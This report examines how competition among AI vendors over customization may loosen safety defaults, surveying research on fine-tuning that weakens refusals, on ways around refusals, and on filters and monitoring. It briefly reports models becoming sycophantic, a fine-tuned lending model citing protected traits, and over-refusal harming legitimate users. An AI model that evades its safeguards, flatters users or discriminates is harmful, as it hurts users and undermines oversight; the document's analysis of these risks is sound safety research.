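# Competition among AI vendors over customization and looser safety defaults

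## What is customized, what is protected, and why competition might matter

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can write, translate, code and answer questions without separate software for each job. A small number of companies train the leading models and sell access to them. Business customers often want a customized version, such as a tutor that keeps to one syllabus or a help desk that answers questions about one bank's accounts. Vendors compete for these customers partly on how much customers can adapt a model. Some adaptations loosen the safeguards that came with the model. A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use less likely, and the safety default is the set of safeguards a customer gets without asking for a change. One product is more permissive than another if it allows more kinds of request or operates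 under less oversight.

Customers adapt existing models because almost none of them can afford to build their own. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of such systems.

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a hospital group that runs intensive care units might want a model that will discuss drug overdoses frankly, including how much of a common painkiller damages the liver, which drug combinations stop a patient breathing, and how late an antidote still works. The same answers could help someone who intends to take an overdose or poison somebody else.

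### How a model gets its safeguards

To train a model, the developer first collects text, images and other material from across the internet and cleans it. The model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When it makes mistakes, the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Everything the model can do depends on these strengths, which are called weights. This stage produces a base model, which has broad abilities but has not been trained to refuse requests. If the data included pharmacology textbooks, a base model can supply toxic doses as readily as recipes.

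A developer can intervene this early by removing dangerous material from the training data. This method is imprecise because whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and why. For example, a toxicologist needs the same information about poisons as a poisoner does.

Most of the safeguards inside a model come from a second round of training. The developer shows the model sample answers, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, including trick requests that developers write for this purpose. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the knowledge it covers, so a model that refuses to list toxic doses still contains that information. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. The model may also refuse legitimate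 requests, such as a pharmacist's question about toxic doses.

Filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as harmful. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a manual for businesses that use AI models through Microsoft's cloud, lists four categories of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and four grades of severity, from safe to high. By default, the filters block any request or answer they grade medium or high. A nurse's question about a fatal dose could easily be classified as self-harm and blocked, even if the model would have answered it.

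A filter of this kind checks content as it passes, while usage monitoring looks for patterns over time. Microsoft's software searches for signs of recurring abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's requests and the answers for review, first by other AI models and then by employees if necessary. If the review finds abuse, Microsoft may slow or suspend the account.

Terms of use are an ordinary contract in which the vendor lists forbidden uses and the customer promises to respect the list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, says that a business accepting Anthropic's policies takes on responsibility for appropriate use on its own platform. The promise doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the vendor grounds to cut off a customer who breaks it. Those grounds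 are of little use unless the vendor can find out about the breach, so terms of use depend heavily on monitoring.

Vendors stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that no combination is perfectly reliable either. A customer who loosens one layer may leave the others intact or may remove the only one that was catching a particular kind of misuse, depending on how they make the change.

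### What a customer can change, and what the vendor still sees

The easiest way to customize a model is to give it a written instruction. A business can place a standing text, called a system prompt, before every conversation its users have with the model. Askell and colleagues discuss a case very close to the hospital's, in which a user claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and overdoses, and the model can't check the claim. If the business has given no instruction, they want the model to answer, perhaps with a word of caution. If the business has asked it to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, it should probably decline. An instruction such as "The assistant is working with medical teams in ICUs" should make it more willing to answer.

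An instruction of this kind affects only the refusals that the vendor has left adjustable. It does not change the weights or stop the filters, and it passes through the vendor's systems like all other traffic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes a large set of defaults that customers may override from a smaller set of hard rules that they may not. A safeguard that no customer may switch off is a fixed floor. Anthropic's floor covers sexual material involving minors, which its models should refuse to write even for a business that claims to need it for training a detector.

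Filter settings are a separate control. Customers can set the strictness of a configurable filter, so the hospital could raise the self-harm threshold to block only the most severe content. Microsoft lets any customer do this, but switching a filter off requires the company's approval. Changing the filter doesn't affect the model's refusals. A model that declined the pharmacist's question before the change will still decline it, so the hospital may well need both an instruction and a filter change, which are both visible to the vendor.

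Customers can also negotiate how much the vendor sees. The hospital's questions may contain patient records, which it may not be allowed to let an outside company store. Microsoft lets customers with highly sensitive data apply for modified monitoring, and warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. If it approves a customer, it stops storing that customer's requests for human review, though it may still run automated checks while processing them. Some vendors' contracts provide for zero data retention, which means the vendor keeps no copy of requests or answers after processing them. The effect on oversight is the same even if a customer wants this only for privacy and not to get a more permissive model.

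Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's own examples or feedback, which changes its weights. (Engineers also use the word for the developer's own second round of training.) The hospital might use several thousand past questions to its poisons specialists, along with their answers, so that the model picks up their frankness as well as their vocabulary. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the examples, and the vendor runs the training and hosts the resulting model, so the hospital never holds the weights.

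Because refusals are stored in those weights, fine-tuning can weaken them, including ones the hospital did not want to change. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models, whose weights stay with the vendor, closer to those of models anyone can download. That seems right for refusals, but it overstates the similarity for the other layers, because a vendor that hosts the model can still filter and monitor its use. The vendor can also inspect the training examples and test the retrained model before anyone uses it. Microsoft runs a safety evaluation of this kind and keeps only the result, deployable or not deployable.

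None of that applies to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. The hospital could install such a model in its own data centre, which would appeal to an organisation with patient records to protect. It could then train away the model's refusals and run it without filters. The developer would see neither the training data nor any requests. Its licence terms would still apply, but it has little means of enforcing them. It also cannot recall a release, because websites that host models can take a copy down but cannot remove the copies people have already saved. The early removal of dangerous data holds up better than the other safeguards here, since a model that never learned something has less for retraining to uncover. But this helps little with overdoses, because a model without pharmacology would be no use to a hospital.

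### What competition adds

The hospital's request is sensible, as are similar requests from a novelist who writes about violence or a security firm that needs to attack its clients' networks, with permission, to find the holes. Askell and colleagues write that the risks of an overly cautious model are as real to Anthropic as the risks of a harmful one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to think so, since customers pay for answers, but there is also a safety reason, because a refusal in an intensive care unit can hurt a patient. A more permissive setting is therefore not necessarily less safe. Its safety depends largely on who ends up using it. Someone may steal a nurse's password, the hospital may reuse the frank model in a symptom checker for the public, or the next customer to ask for the same setting may only be pretending to run a hospital.

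This kind of harm falls mostly on people other than the vendor and the customer, and neither of those two pays for it unless the law makes one of them pay. Economists call it an external harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images that an AI system generates without the subject's consent, where the price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to victims. It adds that nobody yet knows how well existing liability law will work in such cases, partly because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility.

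External harm would be a problem even with only one vendor, but a rival changes how much a vendor loses by refusing to loosen its model. As an invented example, suppose a vendor earns 80 by selling the hospital the standard model and 100 by selling it a loosened one. Loosening also brings the vendor an expected cost of 50 in lawsuits and bad press, and harms strangers in ways the vendor never pays for. Without rivals, the vendor would make 80 from the standard model and only 50 from the loosened one, so it keeps the safeguard.

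With a second, identical vendor in the market, the hospital buys the loosened model if only one vendor offers it, and otherwise chooses at random. If neither vendor loosens its model, each can expect 40. If only one does, it wins the sale and nets 50, and the other gets nothing. If both do, each can expect 25. A vendor therefore earns more by loosening whatever its rival does, so both loosen and each can expect 25 instead of 40. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower a standard one after another although all would prefer that none had. Neither vendor's calculation includes the strangers' losses.

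The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the vendor's own expected cost were above 100, neither vendor would loosen its safeguards. The example also doesn't show that the outcome is bad for the world. The hospital gains from the frank model, and its gain may be larger than everyone else's losses, in which case competition has done what people usually want from it. The question is whether, and under what conditions, competing for customers like the hospital leads vendors to loosen safeguards further than the benefits justify. Open-weight models complicate the answer because the hospital could use one even if every vendor refused.

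Before the current market in customized models, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that competitive pressure can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would, and that many of them would prefer a safer outcome than the one they reach separately. That argument concerns a company's development effort as a whole, but customization creates the same pressure in individual sales, where a salesperson can identify the customer and the revenue at stake but nobody knows who might be harmed.

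States have faced a similar problem. A state that offers easy terms to a company, a shipowner or a manufacturer collects fees, taxes or jobs, while part of the damage, such as smoke that drifts over the border, falls on people elsewhere. In Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, the theory follows the same pattern as the two vendors. One country lowers its standards to attract business, others follow to avoid losing theirs, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. The paper also finds little evidence for such races. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), a survey of research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules, reaches a similar conclusion, because a race requires both firms that move in response to rules and governments that write rules to attract them, and the two rarely occur together. These findings should lower confidence that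 incentives alone will produce a race among AI vendors.

Vendors differ from states in at least two ways. Both want money, but a government answers to residents who breathe some of the smoke and can vote about it, whereas most of the people a loosened model might harm have no say in how the vendor runs its business. This difference alone suggests vendors would give way more readily than states. But a vendor also has a brand to protect, and the hospital itself may hesitate to buy from a company known for recklessness.

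The other difference is that software settings can vary by customer. A state that relaxes its pollution law usually does so publicly and for every factory in its territory, whereas a vendor can loosen one filter for one verified hospital and keep the safety default for everyone else. If vendors do this carefully, it confines the risk to customers with a good reason for the change. It also makes each concession easier to grant and harder for outsiders to notice. A rival that hears only that it lost the contract may assume the winner conceded more than it did.

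## How fine-tuning weakens safeguards and what it costs to preserve them

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to be franker about overdoses may also make it more likely to help with fraud or malware, even though neither appears in the training examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this side effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*.

### What harmless training does to refusals

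The researchers worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI fine-tuned for customers on its own servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They trained both models on datasets of everyday requests with helpful answers, including the widely used Alpaca and Dolly, making one pass through each. Before and after this training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-4 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how many got a 5.

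For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals further, so a customer's engineer can add to the damage by rushing the training. The commercial problem starts with customers who weaken refusals unintentionally, although people can also remove them on purpose.

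Newer models have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless material from up to five fields, giving 16 combinations of model and field, and measured how often each model refused harmful requests across seven tests. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, but by amounts that were hard to predict. Training on mathematics lowered them by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on programming examples barely affected one model but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78% to 14%. Medical training lowered the rates of the two models that received it by 16 and 24 points.

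Medical models released by other groups vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe than the models they came from, but made UltraMedical safer. The loss of safety is therefore avoidable, but the hospital can't tell whether it has avoided that loss just from knowing that the fine-tuning was medical.

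### Why the model stops refusing

Qi and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning weakens safeguards either because the model forgets its safety training or because training it to be helpful works against training it to be harmless. Research from 2026 supports something closer to the second explanation.

Each layer of a language model converts the text of a request into a long list of numbers. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these numbers for harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern that tracks whether the model recognizes harm, and for compliant answers and refusals to find one that tracks whether it complies. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the two patterns were almost unrelated. After harmless fine-tuning, the numbers for harmful and harmless requests still differed clearly, but the compliance pattern had become much stronger. The model could still recognize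 a harmful request but was more inclined to answer it, as one would expect after training on data in which every request gets an answer.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe safety training as building a route from the model's knowledge of harmful subjects to a refusal. Fine-tuning disturbs this route but leaves the knowledge intact. They measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity grew elevenfold in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions barely changed. Copying the original model's last-layer activity into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. In one version of the model, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%. Because an apology teaches the model nothing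 about safety, the knowledge behind the refusals must have survived fine-tuning.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that models answered harmfully before and after training on Alpaca. Full tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA trains only a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources. The tests and judges differ between studies, so only rows from the same study can be compared.

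| Study | Model | Training on Alpaca | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | full tuning | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| *DataShield* | Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 examples, LoRA | 11.0% | 61.8% |
| *DataShield* | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 examples, LoRA | 9.5% | 61.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, full tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% |
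| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

The most dramatic figure, 75.4%, comes from training so harsh that few customers would accept the resulting model. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 69% to 55%, and after full tuning on 5,000 examples it scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%. The LoRA rows are a better guide to what a business would deploy. They suggest that light tuning on a little data does almost no harm, and that the harm grows with the amount of data, at a rate that varies by model.

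Guo and colleagues also warn that they studied only mid-sized models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a larger commercial model in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service to write database queries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 12.4%.

### Protecting refusals before, during and after tuning

A vendor that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the examples a customer uploads. Ordinary moderation tools look for harmful text, so they miss harmless text that can also weaken a model's safeguards. *DataShield* instead scores each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance, and removes the riskiest fifth. On the Alpaca dataset, this cut harmful answers from 61.8% to 32.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 26.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the Dolly dataset, it cut the share of requests that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully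 from 79% to 60%, compared with 13% for the original model.

The method adds little computation because it needs no extra training. The main drawback for the customer is losing training examples. The risky ones tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, a description that fits the hospital's poisons material fairly well. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), another method for choosing training data, kept side effects on truthfulness and social bias small but lost some accuracy on medical exam questions, because most of the examples that improved the medical score also disturbed those behaviours. In a different setting it improved both the target skill and general knowledge, so the loss isn't inevitable. Screening also requires somebody to inspect the customer's data. Stanford HAI lists this as a privacy drawback of safeguards in closed models, and a hospital with patient records may refuse to allow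 it.

How much screening can achieve depends on whether a few examples cause most of the damage. *DataShield* suggests that they do. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before fine-tuning. But Guo and colleagues, who ranked examples in other ways and changed all the weights, found that even the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety left the model giving harmful answers more than half the time. Their harsher training must explain some of the difference. Still, most of the damage from the Dolly dataset remained after *DataShield* removed the worst fifth of its examples, which suggests that a vendor can't rely on cleaning the data alone.

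Vendors can also mix refusals into the customer's examples, and can make this compulsory. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5% measured before tuning.

Later methods change the training procedure as well. *Safety at One Shot* compared several of them on a Llama-2 model tuned to write database queries. Plain tuning produced 15.4% harmful answers and a task score of 99.4. Lisa, a method that mixes in safety data, reduced harmful answers only to 12.0% and lowered the task score by five points. STAR-DSS eliminated harmful answers and kept the score at 99.0, but needed almost two and a half extra hours on a graphics processor. The expense is small for one customer but adds up for a vendor with thousands.

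Seth and colleagues found that several such methods, including Lisa, barely outperformed unprotected fine-tuning and did not transfer from one model family to another. The best method they tested raised refusals after legal fine-tuning from 52% to 94% and also improved the legal score. Whoever runs the training has to apply these methods, so in a fine-tuning service the vendor bears the expense first and decides whether to pass it on to customers.

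Repairing the model after fine-tuning takes much less computation. *Safety at One Shot* describes a repair that briefly trains the fine-tuned model on a single example, a general request for help with breaking security rules followed by a polite refusal. In the database-query model, this cut harmful answers from 15.4% to zero in about a minute of processor time. The task score didn't change, and the general knowledge score fell by a few hundredths of a point. GPT-4.1's harmful answers also returned to zero, with ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many. Tuning Mistral-7B on dialogue summaries had raised harmful answers from 23.6% to 45.2%, and the repair lowered them to 18.5%. The repair restores roughly the level of safety a model had before fine-tuning, which was poor in Mistral-7B's case.

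Guo and colleagues got similar results with 10 safety examples after light damage and 50 after heavy damage, as one would expect if fine-tuning leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The models lost little usefulness, except in one case where reading comprehension fell by almost 11 points. Seth and colleagues also tested patches that add the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version back into the weights. A patch takes seconds and worked well after mild damage, but in the worst case it restored refusals to only 68%, below the original 78%. One other repair method left a model unable to do arithmetic.

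These results don't show whether a repaired model will still tell a hospital pharmacist how much paracetamol damages the liver. The safety tests consist of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The usefulness tests cover database queries, arithmetic, summaries and general knowledge. A repair might remove the frankness the hospital paid for, and more safety examples make that more likely. *Safety at One Shot* found that adding examples beyond the first made models only slightly safer but noticeably less useful.

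### Testing, filtering and monitoring

A vendor that tests each tuned model before release would catch many of these losses if the tests are good. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. Results also vary between tests. One medically tuned model in Seth and colleagues' experiments refused 80% of harmful requests on one standard test and 22% on another, so a vendor could reassure its customers by reporting only the first result.

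General tests can also miss problems that matter in a particular business. Seth and colleagues describe an assistant for credit decisions, fine-tuned on 1,035 past loans. Its refusal rate on a general test fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a busy vendor might accept. But it refused none of the requests that invited unlawful discrimination, and it justified its decisions by traits such as sex or religion in 96% of answers. Seth and colleagues call this a collapse, though the original model had already done badly, refusing 8% of these requests and citing such traits in 67% of answers. After a repair and further adjustments, the assistant did better than the original on the general test and made better credit decisions, but it still cited protected traits in 83% of answers. Only a test written for lending reveals that problem, and someone has to pay specialists to write it.

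Testing is harder still when a business buys a model that a third party has already tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that the buyer must decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model without knowing fully how the supplier trained it.

Fine-tuning doesn't weaken filters and usage monitoring, so if the tuned model agrees to write malware, a filter on its answers may still block it. The vendor pays to run these systems for as long as the customer uses the model, and the customer loses some privacy and has some questions blocked. It is less clear how much these systems make up for weakened refusals. The credit assistant had a filter on its answers, but Seth and colleagues do not report the filter's effect separately.

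Hosting also lets a vendor reverse an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

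### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences try to stop a model from using information it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A search for suspicious terms, which took little computation, flagged about 8% of the documents. In one version the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier checked some of them, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless.

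The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subject and no worse on unrelated ones. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training. Even when the researchers trained the filtered models on the removed subject, the models resisted relearning it for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the alternative methods.

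The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. If that share held for a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, filtering would cost a few million. The company that trains the general model (the upstream provider) pays this once, before it has customers for the model. Delay may be a larger risk than the cost, since Casper and colleagues note that a mistake in the filter may only show up at the end of a long training run, and the provider may then have to start again.

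Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the method more precise by removing single tokens (words and word fragments) instead of whole documents. They removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did no better than chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical requests more readily than an unfiltered model did, although researchers had worried that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it.

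Two later papers suggest that this defence can get stronger. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical text out of the training data, and then trained the model to get worse at medicine during the original training. Bringing a model of one billion weights back to an unfiltered model's level took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, though less in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the structure of proteins, and the lost ability was also harder to recover in larger models. The models in these experiments were all much smaller than leading models, but the trend with size is encouraging.

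However, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for specific behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues report the same pattern and a case in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. A model needs only the ability to write to produce a fraudulent email, so filtering can't replace refusals there. It also can't stop a model from using information that a user or a search tool supplies.

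The last weakness could be commercially useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a vendor hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted customers only. This would give the hospital the toxicology information it needs without making it available to the general public. Otherwise, filtering removes the knowledge for every customer.

### What the buyer notices

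A business comparing two vendors can easily see the price and soon notices when a model refuses its questions, but it rarely notices that a model has become less safe. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model probably don't know they are deploying a less safe one. The hospital's staff ask about overdoses, not fraud, so in ordinary use they would never notice that the model had stopped refusing to help with fraud.

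Published documentation does little to fill the gap. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Three quarters had a safety section, but many of these sections contained only general warnings, with no account of which tests the developer had run or how the model had failed. The number of downloads had almost no relation to how much a developer wrote about safety and permitted use. The researchers counted keywords, which is a crude measure, and a well-documented model isn't necessarily safe. Still, if buyers rewarded this kind of information, models with more of it would probably be downloaded more.

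The law may not make up for what buyers overlook. Qi and colleagues point out that when a customer's fine-tuning removes a safeguard, it is unclear whether anyone is liable for resulting harm, and the fine-tuning may break the legal link to the original model's developer. The vendor and the customer can then each leave the checking to the other. Stanford HAI recommends that vendors warn customers about the loss of safeguards and provide the means to restore them. It found that most companies kept their safety methods private and argued that they should not do so for competitive advantage. That secrecy is less of an obstacle with the one-example repair, because a customer can write a refusal without the vendor's help.

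The most important result for competition may be that a vendor can preserve refusals with a minute of processor time and without ruining the product. A careless vendor therefore gains almost nothing by skipping the repair and has little room to undercut a careful one on price. It can still spare customers other burdens, such as inspection of private data, a wait while specialists test the model, and answers that a filter blocks by mistake. Some customers will also prefer the weakened model because it refuses less. The pressure to loosen safeguards is therefore likely to come more from customers' demands for convenience, privacy and frankness than from the expense of safety work.

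When the customer holds the weights, the developer can no longer filter or monitor the model's use. A conscientious hospital could still do screening, repair and testing cheaply, but the developer can hardly make a careless one do so. Of these safeguards, only removing knowledge from the model works without the customer's cooperation, and it lasts only as long as retraining the model costs more than the knowledge is worth to the customer. But a developer that removes knowledge competes with others that don't, and a hospital that needs toxicology can download another company's model.

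## What vendors sell and which safeguards customers may loosen

A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model in December 2026 can choose from fewer closed models than a year earlier, but better open-weight ones. OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used in their experiments, while Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines have released models that anyone can download and retrain.

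### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI launched its fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The job site Indeed, for example, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write better explanations of its job recommendations. The tuned model needed 80% less text in each prompt, which helped Indeed go from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. This did not require a more permissive model. At the time, OpenAI expected the great majority of organisations to eventually use customized models.

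Two years later OpenAI began to withdraw fine-tuning, on a timetable set out in *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base models. The tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini ended this way on October 23, 2026, and their owners had to switch to a newer standard model or start again elsewhere.

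*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI's stated reasons, none of which concerns safety, are that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that OpenAI sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning.

The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer pointed out that the service covered only variants of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were about a year old. Falling use of a service that offers only old models is weak evidence about demand for tuning new ones. Another developer guessed that OpenAI was short of processors.

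OpenAI's closure removes one way for customers to weaken a model's refusals, deliberately or not. The closure would be surprising if vendors were competing mainly by letting customers change more. But OpenAI described it as a response to falling need, so it would be wrong to credit the company with resisting such competition.

### What other vendors offer

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared which models eight developers let customers retrain. Anthropic offered one small, older model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several companies. OpenAI offered three sizes of GPT-4.1, plus o4-mini. Google offered five Gemini models and was the only one of the three to include its flagship at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every developer except Anthropic had published the weights of at least one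 model, and none of those models had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

A year later, OpenAI's entry needs the largest correction, because two of its four tunable models are gone and the other two are closed to new customers. Sawers reported that Google and Anthropic were still offering tuning through cloud services in May 2026. Anthropic has also started to compete on where its models run. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on December 2, announced that customers in regulated industries can run Claude inside their own data centres on equipment from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. This could address the hospital's concern about patient records without retraining the model.

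Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Foundry, was inviting OpenAI's tuning customers to switch before the closure began in May. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a company blog post from February, advertised Microsoft as the only place to tune those two models from April. Customers could bring their existing code if they signed up by March 31. Microsoft promised that they could train models until at least the end of September 2026 and use them until March 2027. For GPT-4.1, it promised training until the base model retires and use of the tuned models for another year.

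The post also contains one of the few public figures on use: hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models. More important for competition, a model can remain available for tuning after OpenAI stops offering it, because a partner with the same models had a commercial reason to continue. Microsoft tests tuned models before deploying them, so the customers who moved did not necessarily end up with weaker safeguards.

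Amazon sells several degrees of control over its models. According to AWS, customers can tune Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model either on sample answers or by rewarding good ones, and can use Nova Forge to build their own versions of Nova models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the monitoring that applies when customers run these versions on Amazon's hosting service. Software classifies requests and answers, looks for recurring abuse, and may block images that appear to show child sexual abuse. No employee reads the traffic, and the hosting service doesn't store it. If the software detects a possible violation, Amazon may ask the customer for an explanation and may suspend a customer that doesn't cooperate. So if a question about poisons from a hospital triggers the classifier, Amazon depends largely on the hospital's account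 of who asked it and why.

Customers who want no monitoring at all can download Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that it is the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself. Amazon writes in *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) that it released the weights because customers said open weights put them in control, whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customize it with their own data. The hospital could also download and retrain Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral that Amazon compares with Ergo.

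Thinking Machines has built its business around customization. It sells Tinker, a platform for fine-tuning models, and later released Inkling, its own model that customers can fine-tune there. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company doesn't claim Inkling is the strongest model available, and is betting that businesses care more about being able to customize a model. Inkling's weights are also on Hugging Face, so any safeguards on Tinker apply only to customers who train there.

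Other companies tune and run open-weight models that they did not develop. One such host, Together AI, sells its service on savings, control and ownership of data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026). A host can filter and monitor traffic much as a closed vendor can, but it has less power to enforce its rules, because a customer who dislikes them can run the same model with another host. Investors expect this business to grow. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September 2026. Reliable revenue figures for tuning itself are hard to find.

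### Has demand for tuning moved to open weights?

Businesses used open-weight models far more in 2026 than in 2025, but estimates of the increase vary widely. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The Databricks index draws on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), but this comparison counts only models that Databricks hosts.

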